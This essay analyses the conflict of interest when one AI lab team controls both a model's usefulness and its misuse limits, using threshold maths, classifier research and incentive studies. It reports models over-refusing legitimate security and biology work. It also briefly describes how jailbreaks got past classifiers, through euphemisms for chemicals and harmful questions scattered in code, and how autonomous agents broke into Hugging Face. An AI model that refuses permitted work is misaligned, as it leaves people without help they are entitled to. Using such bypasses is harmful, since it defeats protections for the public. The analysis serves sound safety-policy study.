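# Conflicts of interest when one team is responsible for an AI model's usefulness and its misuse limits

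## Usefulness, misuse limits and the teams that set them

Companies that develop large AI models decide how capable to make each model and which requests it will refuse. Customers pay for the capability. Refusals are meant to stop the few people who would use the model to break into computer systems or build weapons, but these refusals also turn away people with honest reasons to ask. A company can give the two decisions to separate teams or to a single one. A team responsible for both a model's usefulness and the limits on its misuse has a conflict of interest, which could affect the limits it sets.

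A security engineer might find what looks like a flaw in her company's software. She pastes the code into a model and asks for a short program that exploits the flaw, to confirm that it is real before her colleagues spend a week repairing it. A criminal with the same code could send an identical request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", work that security professionals do every day and that attackers also do. In its view, only context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one, meaning who is doing the work and under what authority. The text of a request seldom proves either.

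Any rule for such requests will therefore make two kinds of error. A false refusal turns the engineer away, and harmful compliance gives the criminal his program. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system that looks only at the content of a request will block some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, wherever the developer draws the line.

False refusals can do damage. In July 2026, a swarm of autonomous AI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2,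 a model anyone can download, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the same error on a larger scale. They took 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers so often make the same claim. The percentages are out of date, because the models were from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. The difference between models is more informative. One model refused 19.5% of requests and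 another 6.6%, in the same competition, and a gap of that size probably reflects where each developer had set its limits.

### One ability, two uses

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. Labs mostly use the word for help with causing harm. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June 2026 launch announcement for two models, it means help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources and that would help them cause serious harm. But the engineer who suspects a flaw also gets uplift, and her employer pays for it.

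Uplift is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, so it depends on the attacker's alternatives as much as on the model. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same work to other, mostly weaker models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many of them found the flaws and all of them could write the exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

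The abilities that make a model useful are often the ones that make it hazardous. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on security tasks. Its skill at hacking came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, which ordinary customers want. In biology, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task. The same capability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A team that makes the next model better at coding or biological reasoning is therefore likely to increase both its usefulness and its potential for misuse, whatever the team intends.

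The two uses are easier to separate in some requests than in others. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited because it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, while debugging is benign. A developer can refuse to write ransomware with little effect on honest customers. The hard choices involve requests in the middle classes, like the engineer's, and changing the limit on those requests would also please or annoy the most paying users.

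### Limits on requests and limits on models

A misuse limit is any rule that restricts harmful use. One kind, a refusal threshold, applies to single requests. It is the level of suspected harm above which a model, or a filter around it, declines a request. Another kind, a capability threshold, applies to the model as a whole. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

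Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that it knew were probably benign, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". The margin catches harmful requests that look nearly innocent, and a user who slightly tricks the filter gets only harmless borderline material. Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier launch, knowing that the extra false refusals would frustrate users. The size of the margin is a choice, and a developer that weighs the harm of each kind of error can calculate where to set the refusal threshold. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this choice explicit by proposing refusal policies that each organisation can tune, based on the substance of a request and not on the user's stated intent.

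Capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies labs publish on severe risks. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A lab could instead base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Or it could set a maximum acceptable risk of harm, which is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. Most labs use capability as a compromise. They set the thresholds in advance because, according to the Forum, decisions about safeguards otherwise tend to become ad hoc.

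Work on refusal thresholds starts when a model crosses a capability threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" sequence. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy with them. Anthropic followed a similar sequence in 2026. It concluded that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold of significant risk, and in April it released the first of them only to a limited group of organisations. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that blocked almost all biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company estimates that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

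However, crossing a capability threshold does not settle how strict a model's refusals must be. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for approved security researchers, completed 95.0%. Yet OpenAI rates both models High for cybersecurity under its framework, below Critical. It relies on access checks to compensate for the looser refusals, which may well be reasonable, but the gap in completion rates shows how much discretion a framework leaves to whoever controls the refusals.

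### The layers behind a refusal

A refusal can come from any of several layers. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Separate filters, which the labs call classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse and can stop the model from responding. Filters don't always lead to a refusal. When Fable 5's filters are triggered, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

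Anthropic and OpenAI set access by account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass verification. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has one tier that removes the filters around its general models and another that provides specially trained models. OpenAI checks identities and asks for legal attestations. Since September 2026, it has also required individual account holders to use hardware security keys.

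Monitoring comes last, after the model has answered. Some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless, and only someone who looks at the whole pattern will notice them. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold that no single layer is enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* argues that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone.

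The layers make it harder to say who controls a limit. When OpenAI took the filters off GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of advanced requests the model completed rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Almost all refusals on that test came from the model's training, so a safety team that controlled only the filters would have had very little influence over them. For Hugging Face's responders, by contrast, safeguards around the models blocked the work.

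### Conflict of interest and the six tasks

A conflict of interest exists when someone has to judge a matter and also stands to gain or lose from the judgement. The conflict comes from the person's position, so it can exist without bad faith. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears in her court might rule fairly, but she steps aside because neither she nor anyone else could be sure of it. In an AI lab, the owner of a matter is the person or team that decides it and answers for the result. An owner who answers for usage and revenue and also sets a refusal threshold has the same kind of conflict as the judge.

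Outsiders can find it hard to tell a sound decision from a biased one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The underlying model had also become better at finding flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that it roughly doubled its predecessor's results there. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but either a more accurate filter or a looser one would produce such a drop in blocks. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests got through to tell which it was, so it matters who counts them.

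Counting is only one of the jobs that go into a misuse limit. There are six, and a company can assign each of them separately:

- Setting the limit means writing down, ideally before anyone knows the results, what level of ability or suspected harm is too much.
- Measuring against it means running the tests. OpenAI, for instance, designed and ran the test behind the 1.5% and 95.0% figures itself.
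- Deciding means taking the measurements and choosing to release, restrict or hold back. Anthropic's choice to launch Fable 5 early with very broad filters was a decision of this kind.
- Granting exceptions means giving permission to proceed although a limit has not been met. OpenAI's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, and must say publicly what it has done. (Verified access to Mythos or Daybreak is something else, a different limit for known users.)
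- Revising the limit means moving the line itself. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter. Biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.
- Checking the whole means that someone reviews how the other five jobs went. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That was a check on the filters. A reviewer of the whole would also ask who had granted exceptions, and on what evidence.

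"One team owns both" can mean that a product team does all six of these jobs for its own model. In a milder version, the product team sets and revises the everyday refusal thresholds, while a safety team tests for dangerous capabilities and an executive decides on release. Or the teams may be formally separate but share a reporting line, the chain of managers who set pay, promotion and priorities, so that the head of safety works for the person responsible for the launch date. Team boundaries also change. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic transferred staff from various teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Every company's reporting lines meet at the chief executive, if not lower, so at that level each lab owns both usefulness and limits unless an outsider holds one of the six jobs.

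Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or team can complete it alone. The division could fall between any of these jobs, and its effect depends on where it falls. If an independent team measures but the product team decides, the product team gets an unbiased result but is free to ignore it. If an independent executive decides based on the product team's own tests, she sees only what that team chose to look for. A strict limit will have little effect if the people who want the launch can also grant exceptions.

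## How a refusal threshold is calculated, and how an owner's incentives move it

Whoever sets a refusal threshold has to decide how many honest users to turn away for each harmful request stopped. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out the standard decision-theory answer for any system that sorts cases into two classes.

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the developer can see about it. Let c_r be the cost of a false refusal and c_h the cost of harmful compliance, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_r. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × c_h. Refusal is the cheaper choice when p × c_h is larger than (1 − p) × c_r, which rearranges to:

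p > c_r / (c_r + c_h)

If wrongly refusing and wrongly complying are equally bad, the developer should refuse any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If wrongly complying is 10,000 times worse, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and the developer should refuse even a request that is 99.9% likely to be innocent. Elkan similarly points out that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

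The bank in Elkan's example is liable for any fraud it lets through, and it also annoys a customer whenever it declines a good payment. The owner of an AI product is directly affected by annoyed customers, but most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Suppose the owner bears only a tenth of c_h. This owner's preferred threshold is c_r / (c_r + 0.1 × c_h), or about 0.1%, so misuse must seem ten times as likely before the model refuses. An owner who bears all of c_h but only a tenth of c_r makes the opposite error and sets the threshold at 0.001%.

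The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of refusing a legitimate request and the harm of answering a malicious one. An owner who cares half as much as a neutral one about both harms would choose the same threshold. Incentives distort the threshold when they change how much the owner cares about one harm relative to the other.

### A worked example

A filter gives each request a score, and the developer refuses any request that scores above a cut-off. Suppose that the scores of legitimate requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve with a mean of d = 3. The curves overlap, so every cut-off produces some errors. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is harmful, that refusing a legitimate request causes a loss of one unit, and that complying with a harmful one causes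 a loss of 10,000 units.

At a score of x, a harmful request is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely as a legitimate one to have produced that score. Refusing pays when this figure exceeds β, the ratio of the two expected costs: the share of legitimate requests times c_r, divided by the share of harmful requests times c_h. Taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

cut-off = d/2 + ln(β)/d

In this example, harmful requests are 10,000 times rarer than harmless ones, but answering one does 10,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. β is therefore almost exactly 1 and its logarithm is about 0, so a neutral owner sets the threshold halfway between the curves, at 1.5. β rises to 10 for an owner who feels only a tenth of the damage from answering harmful requests, and falls to 0.1 for one who feels only a tenth of the damage from refusing harmless ones.

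| Owner | d | Cut-off | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1,340 |
| Feels a tenth of the harm | 3 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | 2,440 |
| Feels a tenth of the refusal cost | 3 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 2,440 |
| Neutral | 4 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 455 |
| Feels a tenth of the harm | 4 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 820 |
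| Feels a tenth of the refusal cost | 4 | 1.42 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 820 |

Even the neutral owner's filter refuses about 700 honest requests for every harmful one it stops, because harmful requests are so rare. An owner who feels a tenth of the harm can reduce the loss it feels from about 735 units to 350 by moving the cut-off from 1.5 to 2.27, but this raises the total loss to everyone by more than 80%. On a service with a million requests a day, the change would reduce false refusals from about 67,000 to 12,000 and increase the number of harmful requests answered from about 7 to 23.

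A better detector, with d = 4, reduces the total loss from both kinds of error by about two-thirds, whoever sets the cut-off. But a tilted owner still adds about 80% to that total, and the better detector can hide the tilt. Suppose a lab improves its detector from d = 3 to d = 4 while control of the cut-off passes from a neutral owner to one who feels a tenth of the harm. False refusals fall from 6.7% to 0.5%, while the share of harmful requests answered rises from 6.7% to 7.7%. The lab could truthfully announce a more accurate filter and over 90% fewer false refusals, and users would have no reason to suspect that the filter was also missing more harmful requests.

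An owner can reach the looser cut-off without openly discounting harm. Estimating that one request in 100,000 is harmful, when it is really one in 10,000, has exactly the same effect on β. So does assuming that attackers could get nine-tenths of the help from a rival's model. Estimates of how common misuse is and how much the model helps attackers therefore need as much scrutiny as the threshold itself.

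The formula also gives a good reason to change the limit when a model changes. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks. Greater ability raises c_h, which lowers the threshold.

### Refusal budgets

When Anthropic built filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, its researchers set a limit on false refusals and looked for the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within that limit. They did not assign a value to how bad a false refusal or a missed attack would be.

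In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A model without safety training then wrote thousands of example requests and answers to fit the rules, and the team trained two filters on them. One filter reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as it appears and can stop it midway.

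A prototype of this system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by paid volunteers. They were offered up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product.

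The team set three caps for the next version. One allowed the filters to add at most half a percentage point to false refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The resulting system covered chemical weapons and blocked 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on a sample of real traffic, although the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. However, the strongest evidence of robustness came from the volunteers' attacks on the prototype, which nobody could have sold.

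A refusal budget implicitly sets how much harm counts relative to false refusals. In the worked example with d = 4, suppose a product manager caps false refusals at 0.1%. The cut-off then has to rise to 3.09, which lets 18% of harmful requests through. That cut-off would be right if complying with a harmful request were about 130 times as bad as a false refusal, but the example assumes it is 10,000 times as bad. So the person who sets the budget largely settles the trade-off, even if a separate safety team builds the filter and picks every cut-off.

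Better engineering makes a tight refusal budget less damaging. Attackers had beaten the 2025 filters by scattering a harmful question across computer code, or by getting the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and the answer together. They also added a probe, a simple test of the model's internal activity that takes little compute. It screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the stronger filter. Because the probe never refuses anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Attackers found about a quarter as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as in the older design, but that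 rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts.

Filters also cost money to run, which gives the product side another reason to want lighter ones. The 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for the new system. An intermediate version refused slightly less traffic than the final one (0.036% against 0.050%) but needed about eight times as much computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related design for Google's models, with two cut-offs. Requests that score between them go to an expensive language model, so moving the cut-offs further apart makes decisions more careful but uses more computing.

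### Replacing yes or no

All of these calculations assume that a model either answers or refuses. OpenAI has tried to avoid that choice. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model gave full details when the question read like an engineering calculation but refused a blunter request for the same information, because training on refusals had taught it to judge how a request sounded.

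Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, OpenAI's own graders found a small decline in safety on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions.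 Graders rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers on biological topics, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That gap is hard to interpret because the two models differ in many other ways.

The method still has a threshold. If a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, while a cautious overview scores 0.5 and 1, the detailed answer wins with a product of 0.6 against 0.5. If the grader lowers the detailed answer's safety score to 0.4, the overview wins. The limit now depends partly on the policy used to assign the safety score. OpenAI rewrote that policy at the same time, replacing a test of whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing with a test of whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A team that owns the grading policy can therefore move the limit without changing any filter.

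Partial answers also help some users more than others. A student who asks how a type of attack works may be satisfied with an overview, but an engineer who needs a working exploit to confirm a flaw gets little from it. Later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make refusals more constructive.

### Counting false refusals

Researchers can measure false refusals by sending a model requests they know are legitimate, but the results depend heavily on what they send and what they count. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models in May 2026. Each matched set of three questions applied the same task to a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous protein. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

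Those refusal rates were a poor guide to how well a model distinguished risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best J but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests, which suggests that it had mainly begun to refuse more harmless ones. In the terms of the worked example, J depends largely on the quality of the detector, d, while the refusal rate depends more on the cut-off. However, it is not clear that a model should refuse the "dangerous" questions. One asked for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment.

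It also matters which layer of the system refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Filters blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model declined another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the false refusals came from the filters. The counting method also changes the measured rate. On a larger set of prompts, a program that looked for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but graders who judged the full responses put it at 20.9%. For Opus 5, the program's count was too low, at 7.0% against the graders' 11.5%. Anthropic says Opus 5's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. That may well be true on Anthropic's own tests, which shows how much room a developer has in choosing the measure.

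A filter can affect few sessions overall and still make a model almost useless to one profession. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 would fall back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on false refusals. The 0.05% figure for Constitutional Classifiers++ is also a share of all traffic, so neither figure shows which users are refused most often. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

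### Why misuse is harder to count

When a filter wrongly refuses a request, the system logs the block that day, users complain, and some of them cancel. A developer who loosens the filter can see the effect on usage within a week.

When a model complies with a harmful request, it looks like good service, because the attacker has no reason to complain and may renew his subscription. Any harm may come months later, after he has also used other tools, and investigators may never learn which model helped him. Labs can look for misuse in stored traffic, but they find only what their monitoring recognises. They can also measure how often a filter misses known attacks, but not how often it will miss attacks that haven't been invented yet.

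A record without serious incidents is weak evidence that a limit is strict enough. Suppose the neutral cut-off in the worked example leads to a serious incident one year in ten, and the looser one leads to an incident one year in three, roughly in proportion to their miss rates. An owner who loosened the limit would still have a two-in-three chance of a first year without an incident, but would see the drop in refusals every day. In this way, an owner who isn't callous could still come to feel only a tenth of the harm.

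Public reporting has a similar imbalance. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it gave a figure for the drop in blocked requests but said only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. There may be a good reason for being vague, since an exact miss rate might help attackers. But anyone judging the update from outside has a figure for only one of the two types of error.

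Occasionally an owner faces the consequences of harm, or of seeming to allow it, all at once. In June 2026 the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass and put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic accepted that the filter would flag more harmless coding requests, even though it believed the bypass had exposed no unique ability. After an event like this, an owner may give harm too much weight, as a separate safety team might if its managers blamed it for every incident but never for a lost customer.

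### Limits of the calculation

Nobody knows the values of c_r and c_h, and the ratio of 10,000 in the example is an assumption. In biology, Weidener and colleagues regard it as an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder research. The costs also vary by request. Refusing Hugging Face's responders during a break-in did more damage than refusing a student with a week until the deadline, but a single cut-off treats both the same.

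Attackers can reword a request and try again, but the example gives harmful requests a fixed distribution of scores. If an attacker's attempts were independent, a filter that misses 6.7% of them would let him through about half the time within ten tries, and one that misses 23% would do so 93% of the time. This is one reason labs add monitoring and account bans to their filters. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version of the new filters, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

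A single miss is also less dangerous than the example assumes. Building a weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If there were ten independent steps, the attacker would get detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time. Jailbreaks can also make the model less accurate. In tests on Claude Opus 4, two methods of disguising requests and answers cut its accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other.

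The most serious difficulty is that some harms may be too extreme to average. If nearly all harmful answers lead to nothing and one in many millions contributes to an epidemic, c_h depends almost entirely on an event nobody has observed. Careful analysts could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. In the worked example with d = 3, an analyst who put c_h a thousand times higher would move the cut-off to −0.8 and refuse 79% of legitimate requests. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It justified this by the possibility of catastrophe and gave no estimate of the average harm. When reasonable estimates differ this much, an owner can defend almost any cut-off as neutral.

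## How a conflict of interest changes judgement and evidence

An owner who wants a launch can end up with a looser misuse limit without ever deciding to loosen it. Work on a limit involves many small choices that reasonable people could make either way, and an incentive can tilt each of them a little. The examples below are invented, but each shows a choice of this kind:

- How hard to test: a team gives its model one week and basic tools for a hacking test, although a real attacker would spend months building better ones.
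- When to stop testing: the team reruns a borderline biology test until the score falls below the capability threshold, and then moves on.
- How to read an ambiguous result: the model completes four of the ten steps in a dangerous procedure, and the team writes that it "cannot complete" the procedure.
- Which exceptions to grant: a manager lets a large customer keep lighter filters for another quarter because stricter ones would break its product.
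- How to treat a deadline: two days before launch, the team postpones a week-long test and promises to run it afterwards.
- When to rewrite the limit: nobody looks at a threshold for a year, until a new model is about to cross it and the team notices real faults in the wording.
- What to report upward: a tester describes three worrying transcripts, her manager calls them "edge cases", and the chief executive's slide says "no blockers".

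Some of these choices can heavily bias the result on their own. Suppose a model is over the threshold, but the test has a 30% chance of scoring it below the threshold on any one run. A team that allows itself three runs and stops at the first low score will clear the model 66% of the time. Looking for bugs can also bias the result. If a team checks its test for errors only after a worrying score, the final results will lean towards launch even if every error it fixes is real.

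### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Incentives change how people spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

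In the model, an employee divides her attention between two tasks, and the employer benefits from both but can measure only the first. At an AI lab, the first task might be increasing usage and the second looking for ways to misuse the model. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus follows in four steps:

1. The employee works on the first task until the effort of doing a little more outweighs the bonus for it.
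2. Both tasks draw on the same time and energy, so each extra hour on the first costs the second some fraction of an hour, k.
3. The employer gains B1, the value of an extra hour on the first task, but loses k × B2, where B2 is the value of an hour on the second.
4. The measure is noisy, so a bonus makes the employee's income uncertain. She wants compensation for that risk, which makes bonuses more expensive for the employer.

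Together these give:

best bonus = (B1 − k × B2) / (1 + R)

R is larger when the measure is noisier or the employee dislikes risk more. Leaving risk aside, suppose that an hour on either task is worth $100 to the lab and that k is 0.8. The best bonus for usage is then $20 an hour, a fifth of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If an hour of looking for misuse is worth $125 instead, the best bonus for usage is zero.

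This assumes that the employee will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, because she cares about it or enjoys it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home builders' contracts rarely reward finishing on time. A builder on a fixed fee will put some effort into careful work, but a bonus for speed would draw his attention away from it, so a fixed fee is best if the job is worthless without that care.

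Employers can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when two employees are equally able, each task should belong to only one of them. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go together in one job with strong rewards, and the rest in another job with weaker rewards. The strong rewards then can't draw effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure, because the person who earns them doesn't do those tasks.

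The result doesn't always apply to AI development. Some work can't be split. For example, a factory worker's speed affects the quality of what she makes. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards helpfulness and safety in a single score, seems to be this kind of work. Effort on one task might also make the other easier, in which case k is negative and rewarding one increases effort on both. Finally, the model assumes that the employer values both tasks properly, but a lab that undervalues harm to strangers will choose the wrong bonuses however it divides the jobs.

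### Judging evidence from one side

The employee in this model could know exactly what she is neglecting. Psychologists have found that people with a stake in a question also misread the evidence, often in good faith.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which volunteers played the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same case file and tried to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how they weighed the facts. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. A lab could take a simple precaution against this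 bias by having people grade test transcripts without knowing which model wrote them or which result would delay a launch.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant. These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the study's consent form was titled "Auditor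 independence and bias".

A second experiment separated the effect of money from that of taking a side. A buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. The agents also wrote valuations that only the researchers would see. They earned extra if these were close to the valuation of an expert panel, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

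Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and how agents were paid made no significant difference. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, but a similar experiment in which every agent got a flat fee produced the same pattern. The agents may simply have wanted their private figures to match what they had already said in public. A product manager who has announced a launch date might feel the same pressure.

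These results suggest a limit to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy. Weaker bonuses may stop people from neglecting misuse tests, but a tester who works for the launch manager still has a reason to favor the launch.

### Whether disclosure helps

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. The same could happen when a lab that can't remove a conflict declares it instead, for example by saying in a model's safety report that the product team ran the tests and leaving readers to discount the results.

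They asked students to guess the value of coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. In one of the groups where advisers wanted high guesses, a note in large bold type told the guessers so. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

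| Advisers earned more for | Advice | Guess | Size of error in guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Guessers who had the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the increase. Their average guess was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but only because the inflated advice cancelled out the students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth.

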